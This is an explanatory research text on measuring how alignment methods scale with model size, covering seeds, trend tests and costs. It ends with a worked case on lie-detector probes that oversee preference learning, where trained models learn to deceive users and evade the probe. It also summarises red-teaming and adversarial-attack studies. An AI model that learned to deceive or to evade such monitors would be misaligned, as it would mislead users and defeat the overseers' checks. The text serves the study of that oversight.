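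The two studies don't settle the effect of size. Jason's team tested no model above 235B. They also caution that the standard measure of emergent misalignment has flaws and that some related effects seem to depend on size. Their sevenfold spread is still a strong reason to keep the optimiser fixed, because a team that switches to a memory-saving optimiser for its largest model could mistake the effect of the switch for an effect of scale.

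### Training a ladder or using released models

Training every model from scratch gives researchers the most control. Wen and colleagues trained models of four sizes on the same data, with the same context length and 32 layers each, and varied only layer width and the number of attention heads. This approach is expensive, and their largest model had 1.2B parameters, which is too small for many alignment methods.

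Released families reach far larger sizes but give researchers less information. *Instella* (2025) notes that the makers of most models with downloadable weights keep their training data and settings private, whereas OLMo and SmolLM publish theirs. A good compromise is to apply the same post-training to every base model in a well-documented family. Researchers can then use the controlled ladder to test whether a suspected confounder matters, and the released family to check whether the benefit holds at useful sizes.

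Researchers sometimes fill a gap in one model family with a model from another generation. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) trained Qwen3 students of 0.6B, 4B and 14B parameters, but used Qwen2.5 for the 32B student because that generation had a suitable larger teacher. The Qwen team reports that the base versions of Qwen3 14B and Qwen2.5 32B perform about equally well, so going from the 14B student to the 32B student more than doubles the size but may add almost no capability.

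### Why a second family is worth more than another size

Testing another size from the same family may not reveal that a gain is misleading. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* describes gains from random rewards across the Qwen2.5-Math family, so adding another model from that family might only have repeated the result. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers could see from this difference that the gain wasn't general, even without knowing its cause.

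A simple calculation shows the advantage. Suppose a method's benefit varies between families with a standard deviation of 6 points, and between models within a family with a standard deviation of 4. If a researcher uses $k$ models from one family to estimate the method's average benefit across all families, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{6^2 + \frac{4^2}{k}}.$$

This is 6.3 points with four sizes and 6.2 with eight, because adding sizes within one family doesn't account for differences between families. Splitting four models evenly between two families reduces it to 4.7. The second family should have different training data and, ideally, a different developer. If its models learned from the first family's outputs, they may have inherited the same quirk. Each family also needs enough sizes to show its own trend, so a single model from a second family can challenge a general claim but can't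 confirm the trend.

### Parameters or capability on the horizontal axis

Parameter count is an awkward scale for a study with two model families, because a 7B model in one may be much more capable than a 7B model in the other. Researchers can instead plot the benefit against measured capability.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected test results for 77 base models from 21 families. One combined score explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Within a family $f$, capability $S$ followed the training compute $C$ closely:

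$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f.$$

The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families because some turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. *Sloth* (2024) makes a similar assumption and suggests that one model may be enough to estimate a new family's efficiency.

Ruan and colleagues also used this scale to predict how much models would gain from reasoning step by step before answering a maths question. They fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the gains for 30 models trained with more. These predictions were more reliable than those based on compute or parameter count, but the study didn't cover methods that involve fine-tuning. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a simpler formula, with compute and a separate term for each model family, predicted test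 scores slightly better than its own capability-based model.

Parameter count doesn't reflect differences in data, distillation or the share of parameters in use. Leaked test questions inflate capability scores, and two models with the same average score can have different strengths. Matching models by capability can also hide a real effect of size, for example if a method depends on how many features a wide layer can represent. Parameter count within each family is the clearer choice for a pass condition because researchers know it before the runs. Capability is better for comparing families, or for forecasting to a closed model whose size is secret. As with a minimum capability level, the capability score should come from questions that aren't used to test the result, so Ruan and colleagues left their maths test out of the score.

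### A checklist for building the ladder

Hold these fixed at every size:

- the model generation, the stage of training and the use of distillation
- the fine-tuning data, optimiser and numerical precision
- the prompt format, reasoning settings and judge
- the rule for stopping training, such as a set level of task performance

Retune these at every size, separately for the method and the baseline:

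- the learning rate and batch size, until further trials stop helping on separate validation questions
- the penalty strength, so that the models move equally far from their starting points
- the adapter rank, with at least two values

Report these for every model:

- total and active parameters, training tokens and any teacher model
- the number of settings tried on each side and the ones chosen
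- the final training loss and the divergence from the starting model
- the capability score before the method, and the benefit in each family separately
- any difference that remains, including undisclosed training data

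## How many sizes and repeat runs are needed

Even with a well-designed set of model sizes, a useless method can look consistent by luck. Adding sizes makes this less likely, but it also gives a useful method more chances to fail. Repeating runs with different seeds makes a useful method less likely to fail without making a useless one more likely to pass, so researchers have to decide how to divide their compute between sizes and seeds.

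### How often a useless method passes

If a method does nothing, its measured benefit at each size is noise. If that noise is independent between sizes and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of a false pass with $k$ sizes is $1/2^k$, which gives the one in sixteen stated earlier for four sizes.

Now suppose a result passes only if the benefit rises from each size to the next. If the noise has the same spread at every size, all $k!$ orders of the benefits are equally likely. Only one of them rises throughout, so the chance of passing is $1/k!$.

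| Sizes | Positive at every size | Rising at every step | Both | At least one of 20 useless methods is positive at every size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 16.7% | 2.1% | 93% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 72% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.8% | 0.03% | 47% |

With three sizes, a useless method passes either condition fairly often. Five sizes protect reasonably well against this when a researcher tests one method, but not when they test many. Among 20 useless methods, there is a 47% chance that at least one will appear to help at all five sizes. Among 150, roughly the number of noisy evaluations behind each of Chen and colleagues' headline scores, an average of about five would appear to help at every size.

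Adding sizes is a slow way to fix this. A researcher with 20 useless methods would need nine sizes to bring the chance of at least one false pass below 5%. It takes fewer runs to compare the methods at one size, then test only the winner at four new sizes. A useless winner has a 6.3% chance of passing at all four. The result at the first size no longer counts as evidence, because the researcher chose the winner for doing well there.

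Another fix that takes little compute is to require a benefit clearly above zero, such as one larger than its standard error (the typical size of its chance error). If the noise is normally distributed, a useless method exceeds one standard error 15.9% of the time at a single size and 0.4% of the time at all three sizes of a short ladder. The chance that at least one of 20 useless methods passes at all three sizes is then 8%, compared with 93% when any positive benefit counts.

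### How often a real benefit fails

A stricter condition also rejects more good methods. Suppose a method has a real benefit equal to one standard error at every size. Its measured benefit will be positive 84% of the time at one size, 60% at all three sizes and 42% at all five. A researcher who requires a positive result at five sizes without reducing the noise will therefore reject this method more often than not.

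Larger benefits are more likely to measure as positive at every size. If the true benefit is two standard errors at each of five sizes, all five measurements are positive 89% of the time. For three standard errors, the figure is 99%.

Requiring the benefit to grow at every step is much stricter. If the true benefit is the same at all five sizes, the measured benefit rises at every step only 0.8% of the time, however large the benefit is, because noise alone determines the order. Even if the true benefit grows by one standard error at each step, the result passes at most about a third of the time. This is a good reason not to require growth at every step unless the claim is that the benefit grows with model size.

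Repeat runs reduce the noise. Averaging three seeds divides the standard error by $\sqrt{3}$, so a benefit that equalled one standard error now equals 1.7 standard errors. The chance of measuring a benefit at all five sizes rises from 42% to 81%. A useless method still passes 3.1% of the time, because its average is equally likely to be positive or negative.

### Errors that every size shares

These figures assume that the errors are independent between sizes, which isn't true of leaked questions or a biased judge.

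To see how much this matters, suppose the error at each size is a random draw of its own minus a second draw that all the sizes share. If all the draws come from the same normal distribution, the errors at any two sizes have a correlation of 0.5. A useless method then looks positive everywhere only if the shared draw is the lowest of the $k+1$ draws, which happens with probability

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

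The method's chance of passing is 25% with three sizes, 17% with five and 9% with ten. If the errors were independent, the chance with ten sizes would be 0.1%. If they were entirely shared, it would be 50% however many sizes were tested.

A judge that consistently favours the method is worse still. If it adds two standard errors to the measured benefit at every size, a useless method passes at all five sizes 89% of the time, as often as a method with a real benefit that large. Fitting a trend doesn't reveal the bias, because adding the same amount at every size leaves the slope unchanged. Adding a second judge or a fresh set of questions is more useful against this bias than adding a sixth model.

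### How precisely a line can be fitted

Many pass conditions limit how fast the benefit may decline, so researchers need to know its slope. Let $x_i = \log_{10} N_i$ for a model with $N_i$ parameters, and let $\sigma$ be the standard error of each measured benefit. The slope's standard error is

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}.$$

Models of 1B, 10B and 100B parameters span two factors of ten. On a log scale, their distances from the mean are −1, 0 and 1, so the sum of squares is 2. With 2 points of noise in each benefit, the slope's standard error is $2/\sqrt{2} = 1.41$ points per factor of ten. Five sizes evenly spaced on the log scale over the same range give a sum of squares of 2.5 and a standard error of 1.26.

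The two extra sizes add little only if the researcher already knows how noisy the benefits are. Otherwise the researcher has to estimate the noise from the scatter of the results around the line. A line has two unknowns, so three sizes leave one spare piece of information for estimating the noise, and five leave three. With only one, the estimate is poor, and the 95% interval has to be much wider to allow for that. The last column of this table assumes that the estimate happens to equal the true value of 2 points.

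| Sizes over two factors of ten | Slope's standard error | 95% half-width, noise known | 95% half-width, noise estimated from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.8 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

If the estimated slope is zero with a half-width of 18, the method could still gain or lose 18 points with each tenfold increase in model size. A researcher therefore learns almost nothing about the trend from three single runs without measuring the noise separately, for example by repeating one size with several seeds.

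A wider span helps more than extra sizes within the same span. Three sizes spanning one factor of ten, such as 1B, 3B and 10B, give a standard error of 2.83. Three sizes spanning three factors of ten give 0.94, which is a third lower than with two factors of ten. But a wider span often starts with a model too weak to use the method, and a straight line is less likely to fit the whole range.

### How noisy single runs are

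Many tests have more than two points of noise. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models on standard language tasks with five seeds each. On three of the least stable tasks, the variances were 18.2, 12.8 and 12.2, or standard deviations of 3.5 to 4.3 points. A benefit is the difference between two scores, so if their errors are independent, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 5 to 6 points.

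With noise like this, the number of seeds rises quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit $d$ at one size, using the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

seeds for the method and as many for the baseline, where $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds. Halving the benefit quadruples the number of seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that its 35B experiments would need about 11 seeds per arm for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Few alignment teams could afford that at every size, so they have to rely on larger effects, quieter measures or the combined evidence from several sizes.

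Across the same set of runs, some measures vary much less from seed to seed than others. In that study, the models wrote all their reasoning in Greek, as intended, with all three seeds, but their accuracy varied widely. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3B models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds and found large differences in accuracy on several benchmarks. The differences remained when the data order was fixed and only the starting parameters changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, was relatively stable.

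Researchers can also reduce the noise by giving the method and the baseline the same seed, so that some of the random variation they share cancels out. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a synthetic task before ordinary training improves a language model. With three seeds, the baseline scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the gains over the baseline with the same seed were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Pairing the same six runs across different seeds would have given gains from 1.4 to 2.2 points. Even with matched seeds, the benefit on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

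*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds in almost every comparison at 360M, 1.3B and 3.1B parameters. It notes that comparisons of pretraining methods at these sizes rarely use repeat seeds, and that two recent ones at 1B to 8B used a single run per method. At two of the three training budgets, one value of a training setting lowered the loss with some seeds and raised it with others, so a single run could have supported either conclusion. Another value raised the loss with every seed at all three budgets.

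One of the study's 1.3B runs failed because training diverged, so that comparison had only two seeds. Researchers should decide in advance how to count failed runs, because leaving them out without saying so makes an unstable method look better than it is.

### More seeds or more sizes

With a fixed number of runs, researchers can repeat a few sizes or spread the runs over many. Choshen and colleagues favour more sizes when the aim is to predict a large model's loss. They found reports that changing only the seed can alter loss by up to 3.5%, while the widely adopted changes to model training that they surveyed all had effects of at least 4%. They consider it wasteful to train every model several times and recommend varying the seed and the size together. They call five models "a safe bet" and say that more make the prediction more robust.

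Whether this advice suits a test of benefits depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose a researcher has enough compute for nine pairs of runs, one with the method and one with its baseline in each pair, on models whose sizes span a factor of 100. The noise between seeds is 2 points. Each pretrained model may also have quirks that change the benefit by another 2 points or so, and fine-tuning it again with a new seed doesn't remove them.

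| Nine pairs of runs | Slope's standard error, seed noise only | Slope's standard error, seed noise and model quirks |
|---|---|---|
| Three sizes, three seeds each | 0.82 | 1.63 |
| Nine sizes, one seed each | 1.03 | 1.46 |

If seeds are the only source of noise, repeating runs at three sizes gives a more precise slope than spreading the same number of runs across nine sizes, because more of the runs are at the ends of the range. If individual models also have quirks, nine sizes work better because the quirks partly average out. Researchers who fine-tune released models usually face both kinds of noise, but they can't measure the noise from quirks because most developers release only one model at each size.

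Repeating at least some sizes helps prevent one unusual run from being mistaken for an effect of size. Choshen and colleagues found that including a single anomalous model, such as the 2.8B model of the Pythia family, could make a prediction inaccurate, and that checking the fit by leaving out each model in turn failed to identify it. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new copies at each of five Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. Training was mostly very consistent, but the extra seeds let them identify a few outlier runs. With one seed per size, an outlier could make a sound method fail at one size, and nobody could tell whether the size or the seed caused the failure.

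Some of this ambiguity is tolerable when predicting loss, where only the fitted curve matters, but not when requiring a benefit at every size, where one bad point is enough to reject the result. A good compromise is to use as many sizes as a scaling-law study would and repeat the runs at the smaller sizes.

### A trend test that needs no straight line

A benefit may grow with model size without following a straight line. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks only whether larger models tend to have larger benefits. *Permutation tests for experimental data* (Holt and Sullivan, 2023) explains the test for small economics experiments, and the same steps work for a series of model sizes. Suppose a researcher measures these benefits, in points, with two seeds at each of three sizes.

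| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2 | 4 |
| 8B | 3 | 5 |
| 70B | 6 | 8 |

1. Put the sizes in order, from smallest to largest.
2. For each benefit, count how many benefits at larger sizes exceed it. For the 2 at 1B there are four (3, 5, 6 and 8), and for the 4 there are three (5, 6 and 8). For each of the two benefits at 8B there are two.
3. Add the counts. The total is $J = 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11$. The highest possible total is 12, and the average by chance is 6.
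4. Work out how many ways the same six numbers could fall into three groups of two. There are $6!/(2! \times 2! \times 2!) = 90$, and if size makes no difference, all of them are equally likely.
5. Count the arrangements with a total at least as high as the observed one. Three of the 90 reach 11 or 12, so the p-value is $3/90$, or 3.3%.

In general, if $x_{i,s}$ is the $i$th benefit at size $s$, the statistic is

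$$J = \sum_{s<t} \sum_i \sum_j \mathbf{1}(x_{i,s} < x_{j,t}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. Statistical software often counts a tie as one half, as in SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*.

Spreading the same number of runs across more sizes can lower the smallest p-value the test can give. Holt and Sullivan point out that six observations in two groups of three can never give a one-sided p-value below $1/20$, or 5%. In three groups of two, a perfect ordering gives $1/90$, or 1.1%. With one run per size, the lowest possible p-value is $1/6$ for three sizes and $1/120$ for five. Five sizes still give 4.2% if one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, whereas a rule requiring growth at every step would reject that result.

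The test uses only the order of the benefits, not the distances between them. Holt and Sullivan also describe a version that adds up the differences instead of counting them. It gives the same p-value on the numbers above but is generally more informative when the measurements have meaningful units and no extreme outliers.

A low p-value is evidence that a method's benefit grows with model size, but it doesn't show that the method is useful. Like any test that requires growth, this one can pass a harmful method if the harm shrinks with size. A method with a large constant benefit would usually fail, so the test suits only claims that a benefit grows. Its inputs should be the method's benefit at each size rather than raw scores, which tend to rise with size anyway.

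Repeat runs can also make the p-value too low. Two fine-tuning runs on the same 70B model share that model's quirks, but the calculation treats them as independent evidence about size. Holt and Sullivan suggest averaging related observations first, as a cautious remedy. The six benefits above then become three, and the lowest possible p-value rises from 1.1% to 16.7%. They also warn that such tests can give too many false positives if some groups are noisier than others, as might happen if small models respond less predictably to training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used the test on models of up to 405B parameters.

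### Three sizes compared with ten

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 paid workers to provoke bad behaviour from models of 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters. They compared a plain language model with models using three safety methods. The first used the same kind of prompt as Askell and colleagues. The second, rejection sampling, generated 16 answers and kept the two that a preference model rated least harmful. The third trained the model by reinforcement learning to give answers that the preference model rated highly.

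The workers made 38,961 attacks, including more than 1,100 on each combination of model size and method. When the preference model scored the conversations, the models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while the trend was flat for the other three types. When the workers rated their own success, no type showed a clear trend with size.

The large number of attacks made each model's score more precise but didn't add any sizes. If only noise separated the sizes, each type would have a one in six chance of improving at both steps up in size, and there would be a 52% chance that at least one of the four types did so. The team found that the improvement for reinforcement learning was statistically significant, so noise between attacks is an unlikely explanation, but a quirk of one of the three trained models is harder to rule out.

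The choice of measure is a bigger concern. The only clear trend was in preference model scores, and the models that showed it had been trained to raise those scores. Larger models may have become safer, or just better at scoring well with the preference model. The workers' ratings don't settle which, because raters often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, with agreement of 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

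The prompt's effect also depended on the test. It reduced toxicity when Askell and colleagues tested it on a fixed set of opening texts, but Ganguli and colleagues found no significant difference between models with and without the prompt when live attackers tested them. Testing more model sizes on the fixed texts would not have revealed this.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* considers three model sizes too few to identify a clear trend. It used ten Pythia models, from 14M to 12B parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B, with at least three seeds on the classification tasks. The researchers attacked each model by adding text designed to change its answer.

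The results were still noisy and depended on the task. On film reviews, a typical attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, attacks succeeded more often against the 6.7B model than against one with 124M parameters. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, larger models were no harder to attack. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones appeared harder to attack on film reviews and on judging harmful answers, but not on spam detection.

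These are trends in raw robustness, not in the benefit of a safety method, but the same lesson about how many sizes to test applies. Someone who tested spam detection only at 124M and 6.7B would conclude that larger models are easier to attack, and someone who tested only film reviews would conclude the opposite. Testing ten sizes showed that neither conclusion holds in general.

### What a ladder costs

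Small models make up most of a ladder but not most of its cost. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, computing cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Take five sizes at 0.5B, 1.6B, 5B, 16B and 50B, with three seeds at each of the first four and one run at 50B. The cost relative to the 50B run alone is

$$\frac{3(0.5 + 1.6 + 5 + 16) + 50}{50} = 2.4.$$

The baseline needs the same runs, which doubles both the total compute and the compute for the 50B comparison alone, so the ratio between them stays at 2.4. Running three seeds at each of the three smallest sizes contributes only 0.43 of the 2.4, while the three 16B runs contribute almost 1.

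| Design | Cost relative to one 50B run | Slope's standard error with 2-point noise |
|---|---|---|
| One seed at all five sizes | 1.5 | 1.26 |
| Three seeds at the four smaller sizes, one at 50B | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| Three seeds at all five sizes | 4.4 | 0.73 |

Running three seeds instead of one at each of the four smaller sizes adds 0.9 times the compute of a 50B run and lowers the slope's standard error by 31%. Adding two more 50B runs takes about twice as much compute and lowers it by a further 17%. Those extra runs are worthwhile mainly when the claim is about the 50B model itself. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a single 50B measurement has to exceed 3.3 points to be significant, compared with 1.9 points for an average of three.

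If researchers train from scratch and increase the data in proportion to model size, the smaller runs need even less compute. Compute then grows with the square of model size, and the design with one 50B run needs only 1.3 times the compute of that run alone. None of these figures includes tuning. With a fixed token count, trying ten settings at each of the three smallest sizes would add 1.4 times the compute of a 50B run.

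### Screening a method and publishing a claim

The following recommendations come from the calculations above and are not an established standard. They assume roughly independent, normally distributed noise, and researchers should adjust the numbers once they have measured the noise in their own experiments.

A reasonable screen uses three sizes, with one run of each method per size and the same seed for the method and the baseline. Repeating the baseline and one method several times at the smallest size gives an estimate of the benefit's standard error. The screen then keeps only methods whose benefit exceeds one standard error at all three sizes. A method with no benefit passes 0.4% of the time, and a method with a real benefit of three standard errors passes 93% of the time. With models of 0.5B, 1.6B and 5B, each candidate takes about 14% of the compute of one 50B run. If many candidates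 share a baseline, the baseline needs extra seeds at every size, because an unlucky baseline run makes all of them look better.

A publishable claim needs at least five model sizes spanning a 100-fold range, with three seeds at every size except perhaps the largest. These should be new runs, separate from those used to select the method. The measured benefit should be positive at every size, and the whole 95% interval for its slope should lie above the largest acceptable decline. With 2-point noise, a real benefit of 2 points will measure as positive at all five sizes 71% of the time, and a real benefit of 4 points will do so 98% of the time.

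The limit on acceptable decline has to be realistic for this number of runs. The slope's confidence interval has a half-width of about 1.9 points per factor of ten in model size, so if the limit is a decline of 2 points, a method with a constant benefit meets it only a little more than half the time. With a limit of 3 points, it succeeds about 87% of the time. A researcher who needs the stricter limit should add seeds or widen the range of model sizes before the runs begin, and publish the number of methods tried along with the result.

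## A worked case: lie-detector oversight from 1B to 405B parameters

In 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether a method for keeping models honest during training still works on larger models. Their main result was that larger trained models deceived users less, but this doesn't show that the method helped larger models more.

### How the method works

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduces Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), a method that addresses a weakness of preference learning. Preference learning trains a model on judgements about which of two answers is better. A cheap labeller, such as a non-expert, may prefer a plausible lie to an unwelcome truth, and the model then learns to lie. Having an expert check every answer would cost too much.

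Both studies used DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 invented conversations. Each gives the model some background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, new irrigation units have raised a farm's efficiency by 10%, and the deceptive answer claims almost 50%. The 2026 version of the method has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe on about 3,200 labelled answers. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (its internal activity) at the middle layer and estimates the probability that an answer is deceptive.
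2. Run the probe on the answers to about 55,000 other questions and flag those that score above a threshold. The threshold determines the detection rate, which is the share of lies that the probe flags.
3. Send flagged answers to the expert and the rest to the cheap labeller. The study simulates both with fixed scores: 2 for a lie that escapes the probe, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a flagged lie.
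4. Turn the scores into preferences. Fine-tune the model on the preferred answers to get a reference model, and train a separate reward model to predict the preferences.
5. Use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, while keeping the model close to the reference model.

In step 4, the probability that the lie wins is

$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}},$$

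where $R$ is the score. A lie that escapes the probe wins about 73% of the time, and a flagged lie about 12%. An undetected lie therefore still earns more than the truth, so SOLiD works only if the model fails to learn which lies escape.

### Why the trend could have gone either way

Larger models give better detectors, because truthful and deceptive answers are easier to tell apart in their activations. But larger reward models may also need fewer examples to learn the cheap labeller's errors. At a 99% detection rate, the detector misses about 550 of the 55,000 deceptive answers, compared with about 22,000 at a 60% rate. Those 550 examples might be enough for a large reward model to learn the pattern, but too few for a small one. If the reward model does learn it, reinforcement learning would push the model towards lies of that kind.

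Cundy and Gleave expected both effects but couldn't say which would be stronger. They found no clear trend across Llama models with 1B, 3B and 8B parameters.

The 2026 study set the same detection rates at every model size. In the labelling step, a better detector therefore produces fewer false alarms but doesn't catch more lies. This removes one advantage of larger models while the reward model still becomes more skilled with size, which makes the test harder to pass.

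### The design and its controls

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested five Llama sizes (1B, 3B, 8B, 70B and 405B) and six Qwen3 sizes from 0.6B to 32B, each at five detection rates from 60% to 99%. They ran three seeds for the baseline, the standard version of SOLiD, but only one seed at 405B and for some variants.

Each trained model answered 200 new questions, and GPT-4o classified each answer as deceptive or not. The main measure was undetected deception, the share of answers that were deceptive but scored no higher than 0.999 on the probe. This cut-off was the same for every model, regardless of the threshold used in training.

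The most important control was for how far reinforcement learning moved each model from its reference. The same penalty coefficient can allow different amounts of movement at different sizes, and how far a model moves affects how often it lies. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, Cundy and Gleave found that a weak penalty led to undetected lies in roughly 90% of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. If a fixed coefficient had held the larger models closer to their references, they might have looked more honest only because training had changed them less.

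The 2026 team instead adjusted the coefficient throughout training to keep the divergence near 0.15 at every size. For the 8B Llama model, the median coefficient ranged from 0.09 to 0.20 depending on the detection rate. When they repeated the Llama runs with a fixed coefficient, the divergences differed widely but the deception curves were very similar, so this confounder doesn't explain the trend.

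The Llama models also differed in numerical precision, with 16-bit models at 1B and 3B and 4-bit models from 8B upwards. The team tested both precisions at 70B and found the same deception rates within the error bars.

Two other differences are harder to rule out. The Llama models come from several releases (the 1B is Llama 3.2, the 8B is 3.1 and the 70B is 3.3), so their earlier training may have made some more honest than others. The team also used the same learning rates and batch sizes throughout, which may suit some model sizes better than others.

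### What happened as the models grew

At a 99% detection rate, undetected deception fell from 34% for the 1B Llama model to 14% for the 405B model, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in size. With 200 questions, the 14% figure has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, not including variation between training runs.

Llama's decline was significant at all five detection rates under the Jonckheere–Terpstra test. At rates of 80% and above, it remained significant without the 405B model (p ≤ 0.003). At the lower rates, it was only marginal (p = 0.041) and depended on the single 405B run. Qwen's results were noisier, with a clear decline at 90% and 99% (p < 0.001) but no significant decline at 70% or below.

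These p-values are probably too low, because they were calculated as if repeat runs on the same model were independent. With one average per size, the lowest possible one-sided p-value without the 405B model is 4.2%, and a perfect ordering of all five sizes would give a two-sided p-value of 1.7%. That is still reasonable evidence of a decline, particularly as Qwen showed one too.

The fear about reward models was partly justified, because at detection rates of 80% and below, larger reward models more reliably scored undetected lies above honest answers. At higher rates, this tendency showed no significant trend with model size.

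### A falling deception rate is not a growing benefit

The pass conditions apply to the method's benefit, but the fall from 34% to 14% is a trend in the outcome when the method is used. The same fall could occur if the method did nothing and larger models were more honest to begin with.

Before this training, the smallest models in the two families deceived the user in about 80% of answers and the largest in under 20%. The table below applies these round figures to the smallest and largest Llama models.

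| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Deception before training | about 80% | under 20% |
| Undetected deception after SOLiD, at 99% detection | 34% | 14% |
| Reduction in points | about 46 | under 6 |
| Relative reduction | nearly 60% | under 30% |

Measured this way, the benefit shrinks with size in both units. The comparison is rough because the first row counts all deception and the second counts only what the probe misses. The true reductions are therefore somewhat smaller. The small models started with a high deception rate partly because they made up facts that weren't in the conversation. Fine-tuning on well-written answers might have reduced these fabrications without a lie detector.

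Hollinsworth and colleagues give a similar explanation for the falling deception rate. Larger reference models were more honest, and the limit on divergence kept the final models close to them. In a statistical analysis, the reference model's honesty and the reward model's preference for lies each helped predict the final deception rate, usually about equally strongly. They call this evidence suggestive because it comes from comparing existing runs rather than changing one factor at a time.

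A model trained the same way but with cheap labels alone may be a better baseline than the untrained model. Developers use preference learning to improve answers in many ways, so this is often their practical alternative to SOLiD. The results for the 8B Llama model at a 70% detection rate show how much the choice of baseline matters. The team measured them with two sets of instructions for GPT-4o, an older one that allowed only two verdicts and a stricter one that also covered misleading omissions.

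| 8B Llama model, 70% detection | Older instructions | Stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| Reference model | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 74.0% |

SOLiD raised the deception rate here by 34 or 44 percentage points over the untrained model, depending on the instructions. It may still have produced less deception than training on cheap labels alone, which favour the lie 73% of the time. We can't tell from the study, because it had no runs without a detector and its lowest detection rate was 60%.

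The nearest available substitute is the same training with a weaker detector. Let $D_{\text{low}}(N)$ and $D_{\text{high}}(N)$ be the undetected deception rates for a model of size $N$ after training at a low and a high detection rate. The benefit of the better detector is

$$B(N) = D_{\text{low}}(N) - D_{\text{high}}(N).$$

Among the Llama models, deception fell most with size at high detection rates, so a better detector reduced deception more at 405B than at 1B. However, the benefit over the untrained model shrank with size. Both comparisons rely on single runs at 405B.

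Another useful baseline would have the expert spend the same amount of time checking randomly chosen answers. Each DolusChat pair contains one lie, so a detector that catches 99% of lies sends about half of all answers to the expert. Random checks on half the answers would catch about half the lies. Running this baseline at every model size would show how much the detector adds over random checks.

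### The verdict under each pass condition

| Pass condition | Benefit over the untrained model | Benefit over a weaker detector |
|---|---|---|
| Positive at every size | Unclear at 405B | Probably passes |
| No significant decline with size | Probably fails | Probably passes |
| Grows with size | Fails | Grows from 1B to 405B, but perhaps not at every step |
| Positive at the largest sizes | Unclear at 405B | Probably passes, with one seed at 405B |

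These verdicts are for Llama with a high detection rate. The 405B comparison with the untrained model is unclear because a reduction of under 6 points, with a sampling error of about 4, could be due to chance. The weaker-detector column supports the claim that raising the detection rate still helps in larger models, but it doesn't show that SOLiD improves on the untrained model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues instead required that the final rate of deception not rise with model size, all else being equal, and SOLiD met this requirement at high detection rates. The requirement makes sense for a developer, who needs to know how often the finished model will deceive people. But the largest models were already honest enough that a method with no effect would also have met it, so it can't be used to filter out spurious results.

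Training with cheap labels alone would supply the missing baseline, with three seeds each at 1B, 3B and 8B and one run each at 70B and 405B.

### What the trend did not test

All the main runs trained the detector on the same kind of data that later trained the model. A developer may not have labelled lies for the intended task, so the team also tried detectors trained on other datasets. In their online summary, Hollinsworth and colleagues report the share of honest answers wrongly flagged at a 90% detection rate:

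| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat, same as the task | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK, questions that put pressure on a model to lie | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts, simple true and false statements | 14% | not tested |

Undetected deception stayed close to its usual level with these detectors, so someone who looked only at this main measure would miss the problem. The expert has extra work because they must review the honest answers that were flagged. A variant called SOLiD-Defer avoids this work by rejecting every flagged answer without review. It produced similar deception rates, even in an 8B test where the detector wrongly flagged about half of the honest answers.

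The effect of a mismatch can also get worse with model size. When the detector learned from the model's own answers but the training used pre-written ones, false alarms increased much more at 70B than at 8B. With the opposite mismatch, the 8B detector flagged more than half of the honest answers when set to a high detection rate.

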